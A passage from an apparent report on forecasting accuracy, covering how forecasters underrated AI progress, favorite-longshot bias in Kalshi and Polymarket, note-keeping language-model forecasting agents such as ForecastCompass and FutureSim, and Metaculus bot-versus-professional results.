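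Superforecasters made a similar mistake in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In its first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they had missed a new model that had just reached 50%. They also gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems did it in July 2025. Together with the first MATH result, these forecasts suggest that people in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

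An analysis published by the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated AI benchmark scores but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reports a more mixed pattern among 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
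|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

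These forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately than Hypermind's had, but they were different people. Most had worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They may have been more accurate because they already believed in fast progress, rather than because they had learned from earlier misses. They underestimated revenue by almost half, whereas the Metaculus forecasters had overestimated economic indicators. Raising every forecast in response to the 2022 results would have improved accuracy on revenue and cybersecurity but reduced it on software and public concern.

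The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public over time through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

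Nobody can say yet whether they moved too little, too much or in the wrong direction, because the question won't resolve until 2040. Their forecasts of artificial general intelligence can't be judged yet either. The survey defined it as AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected that to happen in 2050. For superforecasters, the year was 2047.

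Shorter-term forecasts already look too cautious. In the same survey, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

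Some questions never resolve. Epoch AI's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework in April 2025.

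## Do prediction markets stop making the same pricing mistakes?

Prediction markets might correct systematic errors faster than tournament forecasters do, because traders who stay overconfident lose money instead of points, and anyone who spots their mistakes can profit. Markets that Google and Ford ran for their employees did so, but there is no clear evidence that the large public exchanges have, even where outcomes arrive daily.

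### From a price to a probability

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If "Yes" costs 32 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to profit by buying it, while someone who thinks the chance is 20% expects to profit by buying "No" at 68 cents. The price moves until the two sides balance, and people read a price of 32 cents as a 32% probability.

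In practice, there are two prices. A *maker* posts an offer and a *taker* accepts it. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. In May 2025, takers could pay 32 cents for Yes or 72 cents for No on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3%. One of the two contracts had to pay $1, so buying both for $1.04 would have lost 4 cents. The market's probability was between 28% and 32%.

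The most familiar pricing error is the *favorite-longshot bias*, in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Suppose contracts that cost 5 cents win 3% of the time. A trader who buys 100 of them on unrelated events pays $5 and gets back $3 on average, a loss of 40%. Kalshi charged takers a fee of 7 cents × *P*(1 − *P*) per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars. That fee adds 34 cents to the cost and raises the loss to 44%. Traders who take the other side pay $95 for 100 No contracts and get back $97 on average, a gain of 2.1%.

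Anyone who knows about the error can buy No, which raises the price of No and lowers the price of Yes. If enough people do this, Yes falls to 3 cents and the profit disappears.

### Two kinds of improvement

Prices usually become more accurate as an event approaches. On Kalshi, the average gap between price and outcome shrank on each of the last ten days before a market closed, with the largest drop on the last day. Fresh news causes this improvement, and it also improved tournament forecasts between a question's first week and its last. Markets would be learning across rounds if new contracts were priced better because earlier ones had resolved.

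Prices can become more accurate overall while a systematic error gets worse. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 markets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities, on the cryptocurrency-based exchange Polymarket. Each market had one contract for each temperature range. Overall accuracy was best an hour before the temperature peaked. But contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents became badly overpriced in the final 12 hours. Six hours before the peak, they won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

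### Corrected errors at Google and Ford

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the best evidence that a market can learn across rounds. Google let all its employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Prices were too high for outcomes that would be good for Google, and they overreacted to news. Prices in Ford's markets on weekly car sales also overreacted. By the end of the data, these errors had disappeared at both companies.

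Cowgill and Zitzewitz found two reasons. Traders with more experience bet against the errors and earned higher returns, which suggests that people became better calibrated with practice. Traders who had done well also went on to trade more, which raised the average skill in the market. An earlier paper on the Google markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that newly hired employees tended to be optimistic.

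Google gave everyone the same amount of play money at the start of each quarter, so bad traders didn't go broke and must have improved or traded less. Ford's evidence is more limited because it covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks. The third company in the study, Koch Industries, had well-calibrated markets from the beginning, so they had little to correct.

### Kalshi from 2021 to 2025

Bürgi and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts, counting both the Yes and the No side. Prices were informative but showed a strong favorite-longshot bias. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Losses shrank as prices rose, and buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small profits.

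The average return before fees was −20%, even though every dollar one trader loses goes to another, because the average counts each contract's percentage return equally. In the 5-cent example, one side loses 40% and the other gains 2.1%, so the average is −19%.

After fees, takers lost 31% on average and makers lost 10%. Makers got better prices, paid no fee during this period, and bought fewer of the cheapest contracts. They still lost money on cheap contracts but earned 2.6% on contracts costing 50 cents or more.

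To see whether the bias changed, Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line to each year's data, relating a Yes contract's price to its average profit. If prices were unbiased, the line would be flat at zero. A line that starts below zero and rises indicates the favorite-longshot bias. The last two columns give each line's value at two prices, in percentage points.

| Year | Slope (standard error) | Win rate minus price, Yes at 5 cents | Win rate minus price, Yes at 95 cents |
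|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.041 (0.015) | −1.4 | +2.2 |
| 2022 | 0.023 (0.011) | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| 2023 | 0.036 (0.009) | −1.4 | +1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.048 (0.006) | −1.6 | +2.8 |
| 2025 (to April) | 0.021 (0.011) | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence in the 2025 slope that the bias was weakening, but the evidence is weak. The slope was almost as low in 2022 and then doubled by 2024. Kalshi also started taking bets on sports in January 2025, which changed the mix of contracts. And the improvement was only on one side, because cheap Yes contracts were as overpriced as ever. Buying Yes at 95 cents is the same bet as selling No at 5 cents, so the last column means that cheap No contracts had become almost fairly priced.

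*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly resolved No.

### Which way does the bias run?

Whether Polymarket stops making the same pricing mistakes depends on how one averages the returns on its trades. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. Polymarket groups related contracts into events. For example, a presidential election is one event with a contract for each candidate.

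| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.4% |

Longshots did worst in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money. Weighting every event equally reduces the influence of both kinds of event, and the average loss becomes a gain. The dollar figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%, because a few winning longshots can offset the losses on thousands of others.

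Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots lost money and favorites made money in politics and cryptocurrency under both of the first two averages. They found no such pattern in sports. In weather, longshots lost 25% when each contract counted equally but gained 25% when each dollar counted equally.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared the two exchanges by fitting a recalibration formula to each type of market. The formula has a slope and a term that shifts all the probabilities in one direction. When that term is zero, the slope works like the power γ in the formula for correcting a crowd. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

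Political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.83 for trades made between two days and a month before a market closed, so a price of 70 cents meant a probability of about 83%. Sports prices were roughly right in the last week before closing, but more than a month ahead they were also too close to 50%, with a slope of 1.74. Weather prices were too far from 50% in the last two days, with slopes between 0.69 and 0.97. At a slope of 0.73, a price of 85 cents means a probability of only about 78%.

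In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that large trades carried worse information than small ones, the opposite of what standard theories of financial markets predict. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. A similar gap on Polymarket wasn't statistically reliable once Le allowed for many trades coming from the same market.

The studies therefore disagree about the direction of the error as well as its size:

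| Market | Unlikely outcomes | Likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all categories | Too expensive | Slightly too cheap |
| Politics, both exchanges | Too expensive | Too cheap |
| Polymarket, each event counted equally | Too cheap | Slightly too cheap |
| Polymarket sports | No clear error | No clear error |
| Polymarket temperatures, last 12 hours | About right | Much too expensive |

Earlier markets also varied in whether they overpriced longshots. Bürgi and colleagues cite research that found no favorite-longshot bias in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange for election bets. On the InTrade exchange, longshots were overpriced long before closing but generally not near it. Sports bets were an exception, because teams losing a match were still overpriced in the last 15 minutes.

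Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, while the average longshot in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data cost 1.17 cents. At such prices, a small error in probability causes a large percentage loss. The 19% dollar-weighted loss in their data corresponds to an error of 0.23 percentage points.

But a different choice of average doesn't explain the weather result. Qiu and Qiu and Le both found, on different exchanges, that short-term weather prices were too extreme. Traders may overreact to the latest forecast or temperature reading. A trader who learned on Kalshi's other markets that favorites are underpriced would lose money by buying favorites in the last hours of a temperature market.

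### Experience and repetition

Racetrack bettors have had far longer than prediction market traders to correct their pricing mistakes. Richard Griffith described the favorite-longshot bias in American horse racing in 1949. According to Qiu and Qiu, Mukhtar Ali found it in data from more than 20,000 races in 1977, and economists were still debating its cause in 2010. Each race is over in minutes and the results are public, so a lack of feedback can't explain why the bias lasted.

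Daily temperature markets offer similarly fast feedback. Qiu and Qiu used data up to May 2026 to choose a rule of buying No whenever Yes cost 75 to 95 cents in the last 12 hours, then tested it on July's markets. No won in only 21% of 184 trades, but it was so cheap that the rule returned 51% after fees. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 103%, and the calculation ignores the gap between buying and selling prices, so a real trader might have earned much less. Still, traders seem to have kept overpricing these Yes contracts after more than half a year of daily outcomes.

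A steady supply of beginners could sustain a bias even if every individual learns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested this by sorting Polymarket accounts into five groups by previous activity. The least experienced group lost 38% on longshots, the next 44%, and the other three between 22% and 24%. Experience seems to help, but the most experienced group still lost about 22%. It also accounted for 58% of the losses on longshots that buyers apparently never resold, because it bought so many of them.

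Some of this difference may come from experienced traders choosing different markets. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared purchases in the same market, in the same week and at nearly the same price, the most experienced group did only 0.83 percentage points better than average, so the losses can't be due to beginners alone.

A skewed group of traders doesn't necessarily skew the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined one election on Kalshi and found no detectable link between traders' politics and the direction of their bets in the part of the market with most of the trading volume.

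Individual traders may also find the error hard to notice. By the two-standard-error rule, someone whose 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time needs about 290 independent contracts to tell 3% from 5%. After 50 contracts, they should expect 1.5 wins instead of the 2.5 implied by the price, and a single win pays for 20 contracts. The exchange's full record is large enough to reveal the bias, but somebody has to analyze it. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that traders may not have known about the pattern, and that it could fade now that it is public.

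### A taste for longshots

People may know that longshots lose money and buy them anyway, as they do lottery tickets. If so, they have no mistake to correct.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots, after adjusting for differences in activity and in the categories they traded. These accounts made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. Six months later, 30% of them were still in the top 10%, three times the share expected by chance, which suggests that some traders keep favoring longshots despite losses.

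But they lost 22% on longshots while everyone else lost 20%, so the losses weren't concentrated among a few enthusiasts. This is evidence against a small group of gamblers sustaining the bias. A mild, widespread liking for big payoffs could still explain it, and would be hard to detect from trading records.

### Why knowledgeable traders leave money on the table

**Fees** explain little of the mispricing. Kalshi's makers paid none and still lost money on cheap contracts. Longshots on Polymarket also lost money in markets with no reported fee. Other trading costs may matter more. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach found that the gap between buying and selling prices on Polymarket was much wider for low-probability outcomes. When that gap is 4 cents, as in the inflation example, a taker can't profit from correcting a 2-cent error. Kalshi also had a minimum price of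 1 cent, so an event with a 0.1% chance had to be overpriced if it traded at all.

**Capital tied up until resolution** can strongly affect prices for distant events. Suppose everyone agrees that an event next year has a 98% chance, and a bank pays 4% interest. A 98% chance of receiving $1 next year is worth $0.98/1.04, or about 94 cents today. If Yes costs 94 cents, No costs 6 cents, three times its 2% chance of winning. The prices show a favorite-longshot bias even though nobody has misjudged the event's probability. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen used this argument to explain the bias in InTrade's long-running contracts.

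Having to tie up cash until a market closes can't explain the longshot bias on Kalshi, since Bürgi and colleagues used only data from the last ten days before closing, and the bias was about as steep at closing as ten days earlier. On Polymarket, some events let traders use the same dollar to back several outcomes, which reduces the cash they need to bet against longshots. Bets on longshots lost more in those events than in others, although longshots should have been closer to fairly priced there if the need for cash caused the bias. But the comparison is between different events, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cash.

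Risk is a better explanation for Kalshi. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%. Someone who spread their money over 100 unrelated contracts would have about a one-in-five chance of losing money overall. With 1,000 unrelated contracts, the chance would be below 1%, but many contracts depend on the same news.

The rewards are also too small to interest large investors. The median Kalshi contract attracted about $9,000 in total, and 2.6% of that is about $230. But more trading doesn't seem to remove the bias. It was about as strong in Kalshi's busiest markets as in most others, and on Polymarket, bets on longshots lost the most in the markets with the most previous trading.

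Market makers on Kalshi may depend on the error. Bartlett argues that they use what they earn from people who overbet Yes to cover their losses to better-informed traders. If competition stops once these gains and losses balance, the makers have no reason to push the price all the way to the true probability. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) reports that makers gained $45,300 and ordinary traders lost $66,700 over about a day in a sample of 275 Polymarket markets on five-minute Bitcoin price movements.

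### A price gap without a mistaken belief

Prices can differ from frequencies even when traders are right on average and nobody has discounted for time or risk. Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a simple model. Each trader has the same budget and spends all of it on whichever side looks like better value. If a share *y* of them choose Yes at price *p*, they buy *y*/*p* Yes contracts per dollar of the traders' combined budget, and the others buy (1 − *y*)/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No, so the two quantities must be equal, and the price *p* therefore equals *y*, the share of traders who choose Yes.

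A price of 5 cents therefore means only that 5% of traders think the event has more than a 5% chance. Suppose those traders believe the chance is 22% and everyone else believes it is 2%. The average belief is then 3%, which may be the event's true probability, but the price is 5 cents. At a price of *p*, the average belief can be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², which is 0.25% to 9.75% when the price is 5 cents. Under other assumptions about how much traders bet, the price does equal the average belief.

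Bürgi and colleagues tested whether disagreement alone could produce Kalshi's prices. In their model, people with the strongest opinions become takers and the rest become makers. If beliefs were correct on average, makers would earn their highest percentage returns on cheap contracts, but they actually lost money on those contracts. The model matches the data only if people shift their beliefs about 9% of the way toward 50%, so that they estimate a 3% chance as about 7%.

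That points to a modest error of belief, but the model assumes that everyone maximizes their expected profit. A taste for longshots could affect prices in much the same way, and it would appear in the model as a mistaken belief. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket's errors in probability were largest in the middle of the price range, where they reached 6 or 7 percentage points. For contracts priced below 10 cents, the errors never exceeded about half a percentage point. If people mainly misjudged very unlikely events, the largest errors should be at the ends of the range.

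Anyone who uses prices as forecasts, or as training targets for a model, can try to correct them without knowing which explanation is right. Le's slopes could be used for this, but Le leaves open whether they are stable over time. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to prices in temperature markets up to May and applied it to July's prices, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

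## Can a language model learn from past questions without being retrained?

A language model can learn from resolved questions without retraining if it writes notes about them and reads those notes before forecasting new ones. In tests lasting up to three months, models with well-organized notes forecast better than the same models without them. The notes also contain general advice and news, so it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the outcomes of past questions.

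### Notes instead of new weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Unless a developer changes them, the model starts each question with no record of how earlier ones turned out. An *agent* combines a model with software that lets it search, run programs and save files. It can save notes on what it learned from one question and use them on the next, so an agent that keeps such notes counts as the same forecaster under the first section's test.

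The model may write down the wrong lesson. In a general-purpose method called Reflexion, the model writes a short reflection after each attempt at a task. This suits programming, where a failed test usually means that the code is wrong. But a 90% forecast may have been good even if the event didn't happen. A model that writes "trust polls less" after one election upset could make its later forecasts worse.

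### ForecastCompass, step by step

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of note-keeping designed for forecasting. The agent has separate notes for each type of question, such as the ranking of apps in an app store. One part of the notes lists factors that help predict the outcome, with the evidence to check, common mistakes, and the usual effect on the probability. The other part gives advice on choosing a probability, such as how far to move it when the evidence is weak or contradictory.

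1. The agent sorts a new question into a type and reads the notes for that type.
2. It searches for evidence dated at least a week before the question resolves, then makes a forecast.
3. After the question resolves, the agent analyzes it again using evidence that appeared later.
4. It compares the two analyses and lists what the first one missed, what misled it, and whether it was too confident or not confident enough.
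5. It combines these lists into suggested changes and rewrites only the notes they affect. It goes through the week's questions two or three times in this way.

For example, an agent might have predicted that an app would climb the rankings because it had a famous brand and many downloads. A useful note would be to check the app's recent movement in the rankings, current advertising, and competitors, because a famous brand is weak evidence of how the ranking will change next week.

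The last step is meant to filter out lessons that fit only one event. The analyses in step 3 can also be wrong. When scored as forecasts on the Prophet Arena benchmark, they did worse than the forecasts ForecastCompass made in advance, even though the model could use evidence from after the event. Chang and colleagues suggest that hindsight can make the model overconfident. Some of the notes may therefore rest on bad explanations.

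### What the notes added

Chang and colleagues used five weeks of questions from each of two benchmarks, Prophet Arena and FutureX, to evaluate the method. The questions cover subjects such as sports, technology and finance. They used Week 0 to write the first notes, Week 1 to choose how many times the agent should revise them, and Weeks 2 to 4 to test the method. The agent updated its notes each week using only questions that had already resolved.

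The table shows Brier scores for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The paper adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, which doubles the scores on yes-or-no questions. The last column is the average without the tuning week.

| Benchmark and method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | All four weeks | Weeks 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, no notes | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.157 |
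| Prophet Arena, Reflexion | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.156 |
| Prophet Arena, ForecastCompass, Week 0 notes only | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.119 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| Prophet Arena, ForecastCompass, weekly updates | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| FutureX, no notes | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.218 |
| FutureX, Reflexion | 0.246 | 0.183 | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.189 |
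| FutureX, ForecastCompass, Week 0 notes only | 0.221 | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.197 |
| FutureX, ForecastCompass, weekly updates | 0.221 | 0.202 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.187 | 0.175 |

ForecastCompass halved the Brier score on Prophet Arena, while Reflexion made no difference. On FutureX, Reflexion achieved most of the improvement that ForecastCompass did. Another general-purpose method, A-MEM, retrieves similar past questions and their outcomes. It averaged 0.179 on FutureX in Weeks 2 to 4, almost the same as ForecastCompass.

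The first week's notes produced most of the gain on Prophet Arena. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants similarly improved after one round of feedback and then hardly at all. The weekly updates mattered more on FutureX, where they account for about half of the improvement in Weeks 2 to 4 with GPT-5-mini and about 70% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Calibration improved too. GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error fell from 0.114 to 0.077 on Prophet Arena and from 0.263 to 0.195 on FutureX. On Prophet Arena, most of the improvement in Brier score probably came from better discrimination. If the original calibration error was spread evenly, removing all of it would lower the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by only 2 × 0.114², or about 0.026, but the score fell by 0.075. On FutureX, better calibration could explain the whole improvement. The calibration figures don't show how much of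 the miscalibration was overconfidence.

The results are sensitive to how often the agent revises its notes. In Week 1 on FutureX, GPT-5-mini scored 0.221 after two passes through the Week 0 questions but 0.308 after four, hardly better than without notes. On Prophet Arena, it scored 0.135 after one pass, slightly worse than without notes, and 0.064 after three. When Chang and colleagues later used part of Week 4 to choose the number of passes, the best choice for Week 4 was the worst for Week 5. Revising the notes based on a few dozen noisy outcomes can apparently make them better or worse.

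Four weeks is a short trial, so the researchers added six more weeks of FutureX questions. ForecastCompass averaged 0.196, compared with 0.220 for Reflexion and 0.227 without notes. Its lead over the agent without notes averaged 0.020 in the first three added weeks and 0.040 in the last three, but it varied a lot from week to week. The researchers didn't run a copy with frozen notes in these weeks, so we can't tell whether the newer outcomes caused the larger lead.

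### Outcomes or good advice?

Notes can help even if the model learned nothing from the outcomes. Even before any question about apps had resolved, a capable model could work out that it should check an app's recent ranking. Writing this down once and reading it every time might improve forecasts in the same way as a checklist. To test whether the outcomes matter, researchers could have the model write notes on the same past questions without seeing the outcomes, or with the outcomes shuffled.

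*ForeDreamer* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback, because its agent keeps a lesson only if the lesson improves its score. One part of the system searches the web and makes forecasts, guided by a short list of written lessons. Another part condenses the search results, using instructions and small programs that it also revises. After a trial forecast, an editing model proposes adding, changing or deleting one lesson. The system runs the agent on a small set of resolved questions and accepts the edit only if the score improves.

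The researchers tested the system with one kind of learning switched off at a time, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Version | Brier score on Prophet Arena (lower is better) | Accuracy on FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Search results given directly to the model | 0.2059 | 33.0% |
| Only the handling of search results improves | 0.1769 | 33.5% |
| Only the forecasting lessons improve | 0.1663 | 38.9% |
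| Both improve | 0.1471 | 41.1% |

Learning forecasting lessons lowered the Brier score from 0.1769 to 0.1471 and raised accuracy by almost 8 percentage points. Both versions used the same model and search method, so a newer model or a better news source can't explain the difference. Outcomes influenced which lessons were kept, but the experiment doesn't compare these lessons with equally polished advice written without using outcomes, and it doesn't report calibration separately.

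### Three months of replayed news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep learning over a longer period. It replayed the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026 one day at a time. Agents had 330 questions to forecast, based on Al Jazeera articles about events after the models' training data ended. Each day, an agent could search the news up to that date, see which questions had resolved, and revise its other forecasts.

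The questions had no list of possible answers. The agent had to think of up to five and give each a probability. The researchers scored each question with a *Brier skill score*:

score = 1 − sum of (stated probability − outcome)²

The sum covers every answer the agent gave, plus the correct answer if the agent missed it. The outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Higher scores are better here. A perfect forecast scores 1, giving no forecast scores 0, and putting 100% on a wrong answer scores −1. An agent that gives 60% to the right answer and 30% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.75.

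Suppose an agent offers one answer per question, always with probability *p*, and is right a fraction *c* of the time. Its average score is

2*cp* − *p*²

which is highest when *p* = *c* and negative when *p* is more than twice *c*. An agent that is right 25% of the time scores 0.0625 if it says 25% and −0.06 if it says 60%. An overconfident agent can therefore do worse than one that makes no forecasts.

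Several agents learned from past questions without being retrained. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best results, with its top answer right about 25% of the time. It was also the only model whose first forecasts had a positive score. Even GPT-5.5 was often overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%.

To compare how well the agents adapted, Goel and colleagues started them all from the same bad forecasts, made by the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved. None reached a score of zero after three months, although they could see that their resolved forecasts had negative scores. If they were overconfident, they could have improved just by lowering their probabilities on questions that were still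 open. People who are given a calibration table often make at least this kind of correction.

### News, outcomes and old notes

Goel and colleagues tested three models with and without the ability to save and read notes, and all three did worse without it. Learning from resolved questions may not explain all of the difference, because agents recorded facts from their searches and their reasons for earlier forecasts as well as feedback on resolved questions. A fact about a candidate's campaign helps with the question about that candidate even if the agent learns nothing about its own mistakes. Notes also kept some agents from abandoning a reasonable forecast when a new search turned up only weak or outdated evidence.

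News clearly improved GPT-5.5's accuracy, which ended at 24.8% when new articles arrived each day but only 17.9% when the researchers stopped supplying them. An experiment that kept the news coming but never revealed how any question resolved would show what outcomes add, but Goel and colleagues' main experiments don't include one.

In another run, GPT-5.5 answered each question separately, one day before it resolved, with no earlier forecasts to revise. It answered 31.2% correctly, about 21 more questions than in the full simulation. The agent in the simulation did worse even though it had the same news by that date and could also learn from other questions, so anything it gained from those lessons was less than what it lost by handling hundreds of questions at once and sticking to old forecasts.

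Some agents also came to treat their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Suppose an agent sees two prime ministers survive confidence votes and writes "leaders survive these votes." Two outcomes are weak evidence for that rule, but nothing in the note marks it as a guess. The agent may then give the next leader a 95% chance of surviving. A safer note would record the count, "two of two survived," so the agent could update it after later votes.

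### When outcomes are plentiful

Agents can learn more steadily when they get hundreds of quick, detailed results. *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that forecasts numerical series such as energy use and web traffic. For each forecast, a language model with fixed weights chooses one of six statistical forecasting tools. It receives each tool's performance on the ten most similar past cases and a ranking of the tools from a small separate network that learns from results.

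Each of the 29 tasks had between 500 and 5,000 forecasts. The agent's average error was 9.1% lower than the best single tool's, and its advantage grew as results accumulated. Once the true value was known, the system calculated the error of all six tools, including the five it hadn't chosen. This feedback is much more informative than a single yes or no, because it shows which tool would have been better.

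However, the agent's uncertainty estimates didn't improve in the same way. On a score for whole probability distributions, where lower is better, the agent got 0.497 and the best single tool got 0.489. The ranking network had learned only from errors in the central forecast, so its training did little to favor tools with good uncertainty estimates.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's tournaments provide the longest public record of AI bots competing with professional forecasters. When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave the outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the bot team gave it about 41%.

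| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (*p* = 0.935) |

The bots showed no clear progress through the middle of 2025. Their jump between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is unlikely to be luck, because the intervals for those two periods don't overlap. The further change in summer was too small to be statistically significant, according to Wilson.

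This record can't show that the bots learned from feedback, because both the team and the models inside the bots kept changing. Metaculus reported that the "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot. Bot makers could also switch a bot to a newer model or rewrite its instructions in the middle of a season, so even a steady improvement by one named bot within one season would have several possible causes.

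A bot can rise in the rankings without learning anything. Metaculus runs simple bots that keep no notes. They search for news, answer a fixed prompt five times and combine the answers. One of them, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also entered the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, it placed 37th of the 51 most active forecasters in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that fall. Different questions and opponents are enough to explain a rise like that.

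Differences between these simple bots show how much the model matters. In spring 2026, the bot using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 against the other simple bots when it reasoned at length and 4.6 when it reasoned less. All eight models that Metaculus tested this way did better with more reasoning.

The software around the model has also improved. The best simple bot finished 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as more elaborate bots overtook it. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Most winning bot makers also adjust their bots' probabilities with a calibration formula and cap them at upper and lower limits. If they fit the formula to resolved questions, the developers are again learning rather than the bots.

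Metaculus could test for feedback directly by entering two copies of the same agent and showing only one of them how earlier questions resolved.

### How good AI forecasters are now

By summer 2026, a team of the best bots was about as accurate as a team of ten professionals. The best individual professionals still had an edge, taking the top four places and six of the top ten in Wilson's combined ranking, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A typical bot was much weaker, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

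Results in the Metaculus Cup are similar. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat, because luck plays a large part with only about fifty questions. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, during the summer cup, a bot called Laertes was first and AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

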